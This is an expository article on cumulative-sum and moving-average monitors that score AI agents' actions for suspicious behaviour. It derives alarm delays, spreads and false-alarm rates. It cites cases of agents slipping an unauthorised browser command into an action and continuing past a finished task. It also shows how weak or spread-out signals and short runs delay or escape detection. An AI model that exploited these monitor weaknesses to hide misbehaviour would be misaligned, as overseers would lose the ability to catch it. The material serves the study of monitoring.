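# Alarm Timing and Variability in Cumulative-Evidence Monitors of AI Behaviour

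## What a cumulative-evidence monitor is and how its alarms are judged

A cumulative-evidence monitor is a program that scores each step of an AI system's work by how suspicious it looks and keeps a running total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. A step may be a token (a word or word fragment that a language model writes), an action, a turn of dialogue or a whole run. The method comes from industrial quality control, where engineers have long studied how soon an alarm follows a change and how much that delay varies.

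Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, takes a hundred actions to finish a task. After each action, the monitor computes a score, which is higher when the action looks more suspicious. While the agent behaves normally, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This distribution is the baseline. At some action, called the onset, the agent starts doing something it should not, and the mean score rises to 1. The size of this rise, called the signal strength, is one standard deviation. Normal and abnormal scores overlap so much that a single score is not enough to tell whether the agent is misbehaving.

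A monitor that alarms whenever one score passes a fixed level either raises many false alarms or catches misbehaviour slowly. If the scores are independent and bell-shaped, a level of 2 produces at least one alarm in 90% of normal hundred-action runs. A level of 3 cuts that to 13%, but a misbehaving agent's scores then pass it on only 2.3% of actions, so the monitor takes about 44 actions on average to catch it. Adding the scores works better because the signal grows faster than the noise. Over 25 actions after the onset, the raised mean adds 25 to the sum, while the random part has a standard deviation of only 5.

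Statisticians call the rule that tests each score on its own a Shewhart chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), attributes the chart's weakness to ignoring past observations. The survey also reports that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart gives the best chance of catching a change on the step where it occurs. A running total is therefore better than a Shewhart chart at catching many mild steps, but worse at catching a single violent one.

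In AI runs, signs of failure are sometimes spread over several steps and sometimes concentrated in one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored whole runs by their single most abnormal step and compared this with alternatives, including the mean of the three most abnormal steps. The single step was best or tied on only 3 of 13 datasets. Combining steps helped on arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly, while the single step still worked well on agent tasks, where the moment the agent gives up dominates. These scores were computed after the runs ended and have no alarm time, so the comparison bears only on whether accumulating evidence can help.

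*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a live example of each kind, both involving an agent that operates a computer. In one run, the agent included an unauthorised browser command in an otherwise expected action at step 5, and the monitor reacted at that step. In another, the agent had finished setting the volume at step 4 but continued with plausible confirmation steps. None of these deviated enough to cross the single-step threshold, but the weak deviations added up and triggered the alarm at step 6.

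### The running total, step by step

The standard way of adding is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Write $x_t$ for the score at step $t$ and $S_t$ for the running total, with $S_0 = 0$. At each step the monitor computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises the alarm at the first step where $S_t \ge h$. The constant $k$ is the allowance and $h$ is the threshold.

The table traces eight invented scores with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$. The onset is at step 5.

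| Step | Score | Score minus allowance | Total before reset | CUSUM | Leaky average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 (onset) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 (alarm) | 0.91 |

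The largest score is 1.9, which even the loose single-score level of 2 would have let through. The CUSUM nevertheless passes 3 at step 8. (A threshold of 3 keeps the example short. In practice it is too low: roughly half of all normal hundred-action runs would set it off.)

The reset is the "max with zero" in the formula. Without it, the total at step 8 would be 2.7 and the monitor would not yet have raised an alarm. This delay grows with the length of the normal stretch. After 60 normal steps, a total without a reset would average −30, and at a gain of half a point per step the monitor would need another 60 steps to get back to zero. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* explains the reset as a restart, with the monitor discarding the evidence since the last restart and beginning a new test whenever that evidence favours normal behaviour.

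The allowance keeps the total down while nothing is wrong. Without it, scores with mean 0 would move the total up and down at random, and it would eventually cross any threshold. Subtracting 0.5 makes the mean increment, the average change in the total per step before any reset, −0.5 before the onset and +0.5 after it. The usual choice for $k$ is the midpoint between the normal mean and the mean expected after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), a single-author preprint on language models that begin to invent facts partway through a text, uses this midpoint. The midpoint has a precise justification when scores are bell-shaped with a fixed standard deviation, because it makes the score minus the allowance proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much likelier the score is after the onset than before it. If the real change is smaller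 than expected and raises the mean by only 0.4, the mean increment stays negative and the monitor alarms only by chance.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. In an example that Xie and colleagues plot, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, too little to see in the raw data. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM, here a sum of log-likelihood ratios, detects the change 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but on the same data it raises a false alarm at step 112.

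A leaky accumulator limits old evidence in another way: it lets every score fade. The commonest form is the exponentially weighted moving average, which Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces to Roberts in 1959. Lucas and Saccucci write it as

$$Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

The table's last column uses $\lambda = 0.2$, so each score loses a fifth of its remaining weight at every step and has about a tenth of its original weight after ten steps. Under a steady change, the CUSUM keeps climbing, while the leaky average levels off near the new mean score, which is 1 here. If the threshold is above that level, only a run of unusually high scores can push the average past it. A window mean levels off in a similar way, but each score keeps its full weight until it leaves the window. *The Silent Cost of Conversation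 History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitors dialogues with the average of the last 20 scored turns.

### From factory inspection to language models

The idea of stopping as soon as the evidence suffices goes back to Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test compares two hypotheses by adding log-likelihood ratios until the sum reaches an upper limit, which decides for one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which decides for the other. It assumes that the same hypothesis holds from the first observation to the last, which is not true of a machine that starts to fail during monitoring. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM chart to detect a change that may come at an unknown time or not at all.

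*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a recent invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, argues for applying these charts to language models. Yao Xie also co-wrote the 2021 survey. People usually assess a language model one prompt and one response at a time, but in use, the responses influence the next prompts, tools return results that enter the context, and users adapt to what they have read. Xie therefore proposes treating the whole history of prompts, responses and feedback as one dependent random process. The analyst scores each completed interaction for some property, such as the reliability of the answers, and a detection rule raises an alarm when the accumulated scores depart from their reference behaviour. The change to detect is then in the score's distribution *given everything that came before*, which is harder to specify than a jump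 in an average.

Xie reports no experiments and does not show that such alarms come soon enough to be useful. The article contributes a formulation that includes dependence between scores from the start, whereas the textbook CUSUM is based on independent scores.

"Drift" has two unrelated senses in these literatures. Xie and colleagues write that a CUSUM has positive drift after the change, meaning that the total rises on average at each step. Xie describes drift in a deployed model or its retrieval system, where the word refers to a change in the system itself. A monitor can have strong drift in the first sense even if the system's behaviour jumped once and has been steady since. "Mean increment" is a plainer name for the first sense, and it leaves "behavioural drift" free for a gradual change in what the AI system does.

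### Measures of a good alarm

Judging a monitor starts with its false alarms, because a monitor that alarms constantly will also detect changes quickly. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common ways to limit false alarms: a minimum for the average time to a false alarm, a maximum for the chance of one by a chosen step, and a maximum for that chance over an endless stream. The average time, called the average run length to false alarm (ARL), is the mean number of steps before the monitor alarms when behaviour never changes. The per-run false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs with at least one alarm.

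The false-alarm rate per token is easy to confuse with the share of clean texts that contain a false alarm, but the two differ greatly. Itkin uses an ARL of 100 tokens, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per token. The generated texts average about 120 tokens, so if false alarms occurred independently at that rate, about 70% of clean texts would contain at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean texts would require an ARL of about 12,000 tokens.

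A long ARL does not rule out frequent early false alarms. A monitor that alarms at step 1 in half of all normal runs and at step 1,999 in the other half has an ARL of 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes this objection in general form and adds limits on false alarms by fixed times. For an agent that works in separate runs, the false-alarm rate per run is usually more informative than the ARL, and it is simple to set. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, another single-author preprint, runs a CUSUM over healthy agent runs, records the highest total in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those peaks exceeds it. A guarantee about false alarms does not cover other aspects of a monitor's performance. For example, *CURA* (2026), a monitor for computer-using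 agents, offers "certified" alarms, but the certificate covers only false alarms.

Delay is the number of steps from onset to alarm. In the table it is 3, from step 5 to step 8, though Lorden, who proved the first optimality result for the CUSUM in 1971, counted one extra step for the observation at the onset. Definitions differ on runs in which the monitor alarms before the onset. Some count them as zero delay, which rewards a monitor that alarms too readily. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, favours averaging only over runs with no alarm before the onset. Delay also depends on the running total at the onset, since a CUSUM at 2 is closer to the alarm threshold than one at 0. Lorden's measure takes the worst case over all histories before the onset.

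For a given ARL, theory gives a lower limit on the average delay, but the delay in a single run can be far from the average. Two monitors may both take 10 steps on average, with one taking between 8 and 12 and the other anywhere from 1 to 40. An operator who must stop an agent before its fifteenth bad action can rely only on the first. The spread, which is the standard deviation of the alarm time, measures this variation, and dividing it by the mean gives the relative spread. After the onset, the alarm time is a first-passage time, meaning the first step at which a random running total reaches a given level. Its distribution is well understood for steady signals.

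Some runs end before the monitor alarms. The horizon is the number of steps between the onset and the end of the run, and recall is the share of changed runs in which the monitor alarms within that time. Some researchers set a shorter limit; *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* counts only alarms within 33 turns of the change. Recall is hard to interpret without the horizon. Dubey found that the same kind of monitor caught 57% of failures with one agent model and 38% with another, at matched false-alarm budgets. The median horizon in failed runs was 8 steps for the first model and 4 for the second. Among runs with equal horizons, the two rates were 56% and 53%.

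The horizon also distorts the average delay, because the average leaves out runs that end before the monitor would have raised an alarm. For example, suppose the monitor would need 4, 7, 10, 25 and 44 steps to alarm in five runs, and each run ends 20 steps after the onset. The monitor catches the first three, with a mean delay of 7 steps instead of the 18 it would average over all five. The spread shrinks even more, from about 15 steps to about 2.4. If the runs ended 8 steps after the onset, the monitor would look even faster, with a mean delay of 5.5 steps, but it would miss three of the five runs.

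Published figures show the same effect. In Itkin's tests, the best CUSUM caught 24% of onsets and raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after those it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens across the detectors. These averages still understate the delay, because a monitor that has not alarmed by the last token might have needed many more. Small samples make averages even less reliable. In one comparison in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of AI agents that train together, a detector responded in only one of three runs, so its "mean" delay among detected runs is the delay of a single late alarm.

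A better remedy comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study. A run that ends without an alarm then counts as a delay of at least so many steps. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) estimates both ARL and mean delay this way. The method requires that when a run ends be unrelated to how close the alarm was. The paper cites simulations with 150 sequences in which the estimation error stayed below 0.01 under that condition, even when 90% of the sequences ended early. When sequences tended to end just before the alarm was due, the error reached about 0.4 with half of them cut short. Agent runs may well end this way, because the misbehaviour that raises the score can also crash the run.

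## Theory: mean delay and spread under a steady signal

The alarm time is easiest to calculate when behaviour changes once and the signal then stays constant. Suppose the running total is zero at the onset, and the scores after it are independent and have the same raised mean. Each step then adds μ to the total on average, with a standard deviation of σ. If the scores are in units of the baseline's standard deviation, σ is 1 and μ is the signal strength minus the allowance, δ − k. The CUSUM's reset at zero complicates the calculation, so we leave it out at first and correct for it later.

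One more simplification, replacing the running total with Brownian motion, makes the problem solvable by hand. Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose change over any t steps is normally distributed with mean μt and variance σ²t, regardless of its earlier movements. It is a good approximation because a sum of many independent scores is nearly normal even when the individual scores are not. The mean and spread of the delay then depend only on μ, σ and the threshold h.

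### Mean and variance

When the alarm sounds after a delay $T$, the path is exactly at $h$, because a continuous path cannot jump over the threshold. Subtracting the average gain from the total leaves the noise, $S_t - \mu t$, which averages zero after any fixed number of steps. Wald's identity extends this to the moment of the alarm, even though the noise affects when that moment comes. The average of $h - \mu T$ is therefore zero, so the mean delay is $h/\mu$, the distance divided by the speed.

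The variance follows from the square of the noise, which grows by σ² per step on average. At the alarm, the average of $(h - \mu T)^2$ is thus σ² times the mean delay, or $\sigma^2 h/\mu$. But $h$ equals μ times the mean delay, so the same average is also μ² times the variance of $T$. Dividing by μ² gives the variance, and the relative spread comes from its square root divided by the mean:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{h}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{h\sigma^2}{\mu^3}, \qquad \text{relative spread} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h\mu}}.$$

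In a monitor with σ = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), false alarms are more than 1,000 normal steps apart on average. At a signal strength of 1, μ is 0.5, the mean delay is 13.8 steps and the spread is 7.4 steps.

Doubling the threshold to 13.82 doubles the mean delay to 27.6 steps but raises the spread only to 10.5, because the noise partly averages out over more steps. Weakening the signal to 0.75 instead, which halves μ, produces the same mean delay but a spread of 21.0, twice as wide. Noisier scores leave the mean delay unchanged and widen the spread in proportion to the noise.

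The cube of μ in the variance also makes the spread hard to predict for weak signals. Since μ = δ − k, a small percentage error in δ becomes a large one in μ. If the true signal is 0.675 instead of 0.75, which is 10% lower, the mean increment falls by 30%. The mean delay then rises from 27.6 to 39.5 steps, and the spread from 21.0 to 35.9.

### The inverse Gaussian law and its long right tail

The mean and the spread do not show how lopsided the delays are. Their full distribution, for Brownian motion with a positive mean increment, is the inverse Gaussian, with density

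$$f(t) = \frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right), \qquad t > 0.$$

The same law applies to other processes that drift noisily towards a boundary. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (Salariseddigh and Deppe, 2026) uses it for the travel time of a molecule that a current carries towards an absorbing wall. The distance to the wall corresponds to h, and the speed of the current to μ.

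The density is the product of two quantities. The first is the height at level h of the bell curve that describes the total after t steps, which includes every path at h at time t, even those that crossed h earlier and came back. Multiplying by the second, h/t, leaves only the paths that reach h for the first time.

For the monitor above at a signal strength of 1, the most likely delay is about 9 steps, the median is about 12 and the mean is 13.8. One run in twenty takes more than 28 steps, and one in a hundred takes more than 39. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put the one-in-a-hundred delay at 31 steps and would place 3% of the alarms before the onset.

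The tail is on the right because a delay is roughly a distance divided by a speed, so a drop in speed lengthens the delay more than an equal rise shortens it. If the scores in one run happen to add 0.7 per step instead of 0.5, the alarm comes after about 10 steps, four earlier than the mean. If they add 0.3, it comes after about 23, nine later. The total may also fall below zero early in a run, and it then has further to climb at half a point per step.

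Weaker signals lengthen the tail of the delay distribution. Far into the tail, the share of runs still without an alarm is multiplied by about $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$ at each step, so it halves about every 5.5 steps at a signal strength of 1 and about every 22 steps at 0.75. This matters most when runs are short. If 20 steps remain after the onset, then under the inverse Gaussian the monitor has an 83% chance of raising its alarm in time at a signal strength of 1, and 46% at 0.75.

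Lee (2026), in *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels*, another study of particles drifting towards a wall, uses a characteristic length that helps distinguish a regular alarm from an erratic one. In the present notation this length is σ²/μ. A particle moves fairly steadily towards a wall many such lengths away, but wanders if the wall is close by that measure. The squared relative spread of the alarm time equals this length divided by the threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 6.91 and the length is 2 at a signal strength of 1. At a strength of 0.75 the length is 4, so the alarm time varies much more.

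When the signal only matches the allowance, μ is zero and the inverse Gaussian no longer applies. Salariseddigh and Deppe note that the travel time then follows a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean. If the current flows away from the wall, some molecules never reach it. A total without a reset would behave the same way, so some changed runs would never set off the alarm.

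### Noise divided by slope

Geometrically, the spread of the alarm time is roughly the noise in the total at the crossing, divided by the slope of the total there. On a graph, the totals of many runs form a band around a straight line that rises by μ per step and reaches the threshold after h/μ steps. At that point, the band has a standard deviation of σ√(h/μ), which is 3.7 in the example. A run that is 3.7 below the line needs 3.7/0.5 = 7.4 more steps to reach the threshold, and a run that is 3.7 above it got there about as many steps early.

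In this form the rule requires only that the total's slope stay about the same across the width of the band, so it does not depend on Brownian motion or on a straight line. It gives a first estimate for correlated scores, which change the noise, and for signals that grow or fade, which change the slope.

The rule also shows why a leaky accumulator's alarm times vary widely when its threshold is close to the level where its mean flattens out. For example, an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.2 has a mean of $1 - 0.8^t$ at t steps after the onset of a signal of strength 1. The mean passes 0.6 after about 4 steps, when it is rising by 0.09 per step, and passes 0.9 after about 10 steps, when it is rising by only 0.02 per step. The noise is about 0.3 at both points, so the rule gives a spread of a little over 3 steps for the lower threshold and about 15 for the higher one.

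A spread of 15 steps around a crossing at step 10 is too large to take literally. Where the curve is almost flat, noise can push the average over the threshold well before the mean reaches it, or leave the average below the threshold for a long time. The alarm then depends on when a few high scores happen to occur close together, and the slope is of little use for predicting its timing.

### Fixed and retuned monitors

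The effect of signal strength on the spread depends on whether the designer adjusts the monitor to the signal. The usual midpoint rule sets the allowance at 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, and *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university teaching slides, gives 0.5 as the common default. For a fixed monitor, which keeps this setting whatever signal arrives, halving μ doubles the mean delay and multiplies the spread by 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8, so the relative spread grows by about 40%.

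A retuned monitor uses the correct allowance for each signal. It adds up log-likelihood ratios, and for bell-shaped scores with a baseline standard deviation of 1 each ratio is

$$z_t = \delta x_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

After the onset, $z_t$ has mean δ²/2, which is the divergence D, the average evidence per step that behaviour has changed. Its variance is δ², or 2D. Putting these into the general formulas gives a mean delay of h/D and a spread of √(2h)/D. A weaker signal increases both by the same factor, so the relative spread is √(2/h) for any signal strength, or 0.54 at h = 6.91.

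The table compares the two monitors at h = 6.91. All figures come from the simple formulas, without corrections.

| Signal strength δ | Fixed: mean | Fixed: spread | Fixed: relative spread | Retuned: mean | Retuned: spread | Retuned: relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 0.76 | 24.6 | 13.2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 0.54 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.54 |

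The monitors are identical at a signal strength of 1, the value the fixed monitor is built for. At 0.75, the retuned monitor is only about three steps faster on average, but its spread is more than a third smaller. In the units of the original scores, retuning lowers the allowance from 0.5 to 0.375 and raises the threshold from 6.91 to 9.21. The total has to rise further, but it gains 0.375 per step instead of 0.25, and this faster rise narrows the spread.

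At a signal strength of 2, retuning instead raises the allowance to 1 and lowers the threshold to 3.46. The alarm comes about a step sooner on average, but the spread grows from 1.4 to 1.9 steps because the noise has fewer steps over which to average out. Retuning therefore does not always make a monitor more predictable in absolute terms.

Retuning requires knowing the signal in advance, which is realistic in some laboratories. Roda-Salichs, Gasbarri and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor*, ran a log-likelihood-ratio CUSUM on an atomic sensor of magnetic fields, with a statistical model of the readings before and after the change. A monitor of AI behaviour usually has data on normal runs and much less on the misbehaviour it should catch, so its designer has to guess δ. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in the standard textbook *Detection of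 Abrupt Changes*, point out that the CUSUM is no longer optimal when the actual change differs from the assumed one. They also describe a monitor that searches over a range of possible signals but needs a higher threshold for the same false-alarm time.

The constant relative spread also depends on the shape of the score distribution. It holds because the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is exactly twice its mean when scores are normally distributed and shift without changing their standard deviation. For other scores, it holds approximately when the change is small and can fail badly when the change is large.

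### Correcting for the reset

The CUSUM's reset shortens the delay, and it helps most in the runs that would otherwise have been slowest. Basseville and Nikiforov, following a derivation by Reynolds from 1975, give the mean delay from a start at zero. Rearranged, it is

$$\text{mean} = \frac{h}{\mu} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\left(1 - e^{-2\mu h/\sigma^2}\right).$$

At a signal strength of 1, the second term is almost exactly 2 steps, which lowers the mean from 13.8 to 11.8. The reduction as a fraction of the simple mean is about half the square of the relative spread. This fraction is 14% at a signal strength of 1 and 5% at 2, where the total rarely returns to zero.

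The reset trims the spread more than the mean. For Brownian motion with a reset, the variance of the delay is

$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{\mu^3} - \frac{5\sigma^4}{4\mu^4}$$

plus terms that become negligible when μh is large compared with σ². In the example this reduces the spread from 7.4 to 6.0 steps. The runs that sink far below zero and take a long time to recover make up much of the inverse Gaussian's right tail, and the reset prevents exactly those excursions.

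With the reset included, the mean delay is no longer infinite when the mean increment is zero. The formula's limit in that case is h²/σ², or about 48 steps in the example. The total cannot fall below zero, so random variation eventually carries it over the threshold, just as it does in a false alarm.

These formulas assume that the total is zero at the onset, which Basseville and Nikiforov show to be the worst case. The same Brownian calculation gives a shorter delay from a higher starting point. A CUSUM that is already at 2 when behaviour changes alarms after 9.6 steps on average, 2.3 steps sooner than one that starts from zero. The difference is less than the 4 steps needed to climb two points at half a point per step, because the reset speeds up the climb from zero more than the climb from 2. Averaged over the positions that the total takes during normal behaviour, the delay in the example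 is about one step shorter than from zero.

### Correcting for overshoot

Real scores arrive one at a time, and the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. In the eight-step example of a CUSUM with a threshold of 3, the total went from 2.6 to 3.7. The extra 0.7, called the overshoot, is evidence beyond what was required to raise the alarm, and collecting it takes time.

David Siegmund worked out a correction for this, which Basseville and Nikiforov present for bell-shaped scores. It keeps the formula for the mean delay but replaces the threshold h with h + 1.166σ. Half of the addition, 0.583σ, is the average overshoot when the mean increment is small. The other half corrects for the resets at zero. The Brownian formula assumes a continuous path, which would dip below zero between steps and be lifted slightly each time. A real monitor checks the total only once per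 step and resets it less often, so the formula overstates how much the resets raise the total.

In the worked example, the effective threshold rises from 6.91 to 8.08 and the mean delay from 11.8 to 14.2 steps. Basseville and Nikiforov also give an upper bound on the mean delay that does not rely on Brownian motion. For this monitor, the bound is 15.8 steps.

The corrected value of 14.2 is close to the original 13.8 because the two corrections nearly cancel in this example. The reset shortens the delay by about σ²/(2μ²) steps, and the overshoot correction adds 1.166σ/μ. These are equal when μ is about 0.43σ, which for the default allowance means a signal strength of about 0.93. The simple law overstates the delay for weaker signals and understates it for stronger ones.

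Applying both corrections to the mean and the variance changes the comparison between the fixed and retuned monitors.

| Signal strength δ | Fixed: mean | Fixed: spread | Retuned: mean | Retuned: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24.4 | 14.8 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

(The shorter formula for the variance, without the negligible terms, gives 14.0 instead of 14.8 for the fixed monitor at the weakest signal, where those terms are not quite negligible.)

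When the signal weakens from 1 to 0.75, the fixed monitor's mean delay now grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, and its spread by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8. The spread still grows faster than the mean, so the main conclusion holds, but the effect is smaller. At 0.75, retuning still reduces the spread by more than a fifth but hardly changes the mean delay. The retuned monitor has a somewhat longer false-alarm time here, and giving up that extra time could shorten the mean delay by about one more step. Its relative spread also stays nearly constant, between 0.45 and 0.48, but is lower than the simple value of 0.54.

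Basseville and Nikiforov tested the formulas for the mean against a numerical solution of the exact equations, for a CUSUM with σ = 1 and a threshold of 3. The table lists their results alongside values from the simple formula h/μ.

| Mean increment μ | h/μ | With reset | With reset and overshoot | Numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 9.0 | 17.36 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.36 | 6.53 |
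| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.78 | 2.56 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.96 | 2.12 |

Correcting only for the reset makes the estimate worse than h/μ wherever the mean increment is positive, because it removes one of two errors that partly offset each other. With both corrections, the formula is within 3% of the numerical solution up to μ = 1. The threshold h used here is less than half the one in the worked example, so the overshoot is large relative to it, which makes this a demanding test.

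The corrected formula also covers signals weaker than the allowance. If the mean score rises by only 0.4, the mean increment in the worked example is −0.1, and the monitor takes about 121 steps to raise an alarm. An agent run of a hundred actions would usually end before the alarm.

### Strong signals, few steps and discrete scores

The corrected formula becomes less accurate as the signal grows, and the table shows that it is about 8% too low at μ = 2. Siegmund's constant describes the overshoot when each step raises the total only slightly on average. A strong signal raises the total by more per step, so the overshoot is larger.

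When the signal is very strong, the total reaches the threshold in a few large jumps, so it can't be treated as climbing smoothly. Suppose scores in the worked example rise by five standard deviations. The simple law gives a delay of 1.5 steps and the corrected formula gives 1.8. But the total is about 4.5 after one step and about 9 after two, and the threshold is 6.91. The alarm therefore comes at step 2 in about 92% of runs and at step 3 in most of the others, with a mean delay of 2.1 steps. For delays this short, it is better to calculate the chance of an alarm at each step separately.

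A short mean delay also causes trouble because a sum becomes bell-shaped only when it has enough terms, and five steps may be too few. If most scores are small but an occasional one is very large, a single score can carry the total most of the way to the threshold. The alarm time then depends on when that score comes, which σ alone cannot describe.

Discrete scores have both problems. Suppose a monitor only flags or passes each action, and it flags 5% of normal actions and 30% of actions after the onset. The log-likelihood ratio is +1.79 for a flag and −0.31 for a pass. The divergence is 0.32 per step and the variance is 0.92, well above twice the divergence. The simple formulas give a mean delay of 21 steps and a relative spread of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for bell-shaped scores at the same threshold.

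The total also takes only certain values. Three flags in a row bring it to 5.4 and four bring it to 7.2, so any threshold between those values, including 6.91, produces an alarm at the fourth consecutive flag. The smooth formulas would wrongly show that moving the threshold within that range changes the delay for such a run.

*Parity-Skeleton First-Passage Dynamics and Optimal Intervention in Two-Sided Discrete Monitoring Systems* (Liang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the inverse Gaussian with an exactly solvable discrete process. The total moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the monitor stops when the total reaches a barrier on either side. With barriers at +10 and −10, this can happen only after an even number of steps, so half of the delays that the inverse Gaussian allows are impossible. Liang handles this by counting steps in pairs.

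The exact means show when h/μ is reliable. With a 60% chance of moving up and barriers 20 units away, the mean increment is 0.2 and h/μ gives 100 steps, which matches Liang's exact value. With a 55% chance and barriers 10 units away, h/μ again gives 100 steps, but the exact mean is only about 76. The upward tendency is weaker in this second case and the barriers are closer, so more than a tenth of the runs end at the lower barrier. Like the reset, the lower barrier reduces the mean by cutting short runs that would have wandered down and come back late.

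Liang then tests the shape of the inverse Gaussian by using it to schedule a supervisor's review. An unplanned crossing before the review costs five times as much as the review. Liang chooses the review time using an inverse Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, and calculates how much more this costs than the best schedule. The extra cost is 0% to 0.5% when the total tends to move in one direction, and 4% to 5% when it has no preferred direction. The Weibull distribution, a common model of component lifetimes, adds 3% to 11% in the directed cases but does better than the inverse Gaussian in the undirected ones.

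The result partly supports the inverse Gaussian for steady signals. Liang supplied the exact mean and variance, so the comparison does not test the formulas for them. Steps of 1 land exactly on a barrier, so there is no overshoot. In the directed cases, the best review time is less than half the mean crossing time, so the decision depends on the early part of the distribution and hardly on the right tail.

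Liang's theory bears on the tail of the alarm-time distribution. Under the inverse Gaussian, the chance that a run without an alarm so far will raise one at the next step first rises and then declines, because the remaining runs are increasingly those whose totals have moved far from the threshold. This chance, counted over pairs of steps, never declines when the total is confined between two barriers, because the total cannot move far. A CUSUM's reset similarly limits how far the total can fall, so the inverse Gaussian is likely to overstate how often a CUSUM takes an extremely long time to raise an alarm.

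When the approximations are not good enough, a computer can calculate the distribution of the delay directly. The mean delay from a given total is one step plus the probability-weighted average of the mean delays from the possible next totals. Basseville and Nikiforov turn this kind of relation into a set of linear equations by restricting the total to a limited number of values. Liang's process needs no such rounding, because its total already takes only whole values. A matrix holds the chance of moving from each value to any other without an alarm, and its nth power gives the chance that there has been no alarm after n steps. The same method works for a CUSUM with any known distribution of independent scores, including flags, and it gives the whole tail as well as the mean and the spread.

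## Theory: false alarms and the shortest possible delay

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds relatively little delay. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the mean time to a false alarm (the ARL) grows exponentially.

### Why the ARL grows exponentially

The Brownian formula for the mean delay of a CUSUM with a reset also gives the ARL, because it holds for negative mean increments too. In the worked example, the allowance of 0.5 makes the total a sum of log-likelihood ratios for a signal strength of 1. During normal behaviour μ is −0.5 and σ is 1, so the formula becomes

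$$\text{ARL} = 2\,(e^{h} - h - 1).$$

After the onset, μ is +0.5 and the same formula gives a mean delay of $2(h - 1 + e^{-h})$. The exponential term dominates the ARL but is negligible in the delay. At h = 6.91, the ARL is about 1,980 steps.

Siegmund's correction for scores that arrive one at a time raises this to about 6,400 steps. It adds 1.166 to the threshold, which multiplies the ARL by 3.2 because the threshold appears in an exponent in the ARL formula. The same change adds only 2.3 steps to the mean delay. The table applies the correction to both figures.

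| Threshold h | ARL | Mean delay at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 6.91 | 6,400 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 |
| 9 | 52,000 | 18.3 |

Raising the threshold by one point multiplies the ARL by a little under three and adds two steps to the delay, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 steps.

The exponential comes from a property of likelihood ratios and does not depend on Brownian motion. A score has density $p_0$ before the onset and $p_1$ after it. Under normal behaviour the likelihood ratio $p_1/p_0$ has a mean of 1, because averaging it over $p_0$ gives the total area under $p_1$, which is 1. A product of independent ratios therefore also has a mean of 1, over any number of steps. If more than one normal sequence in 1,000 ever brought this product up to 1,000, those sequences alone would raise the mean above 1. The logarithm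 of 1,000 is 6.91, so a sum of log-likelihood ratios that starts at zero has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 6.91. In general, the chance of ever reaching a threshold $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$.

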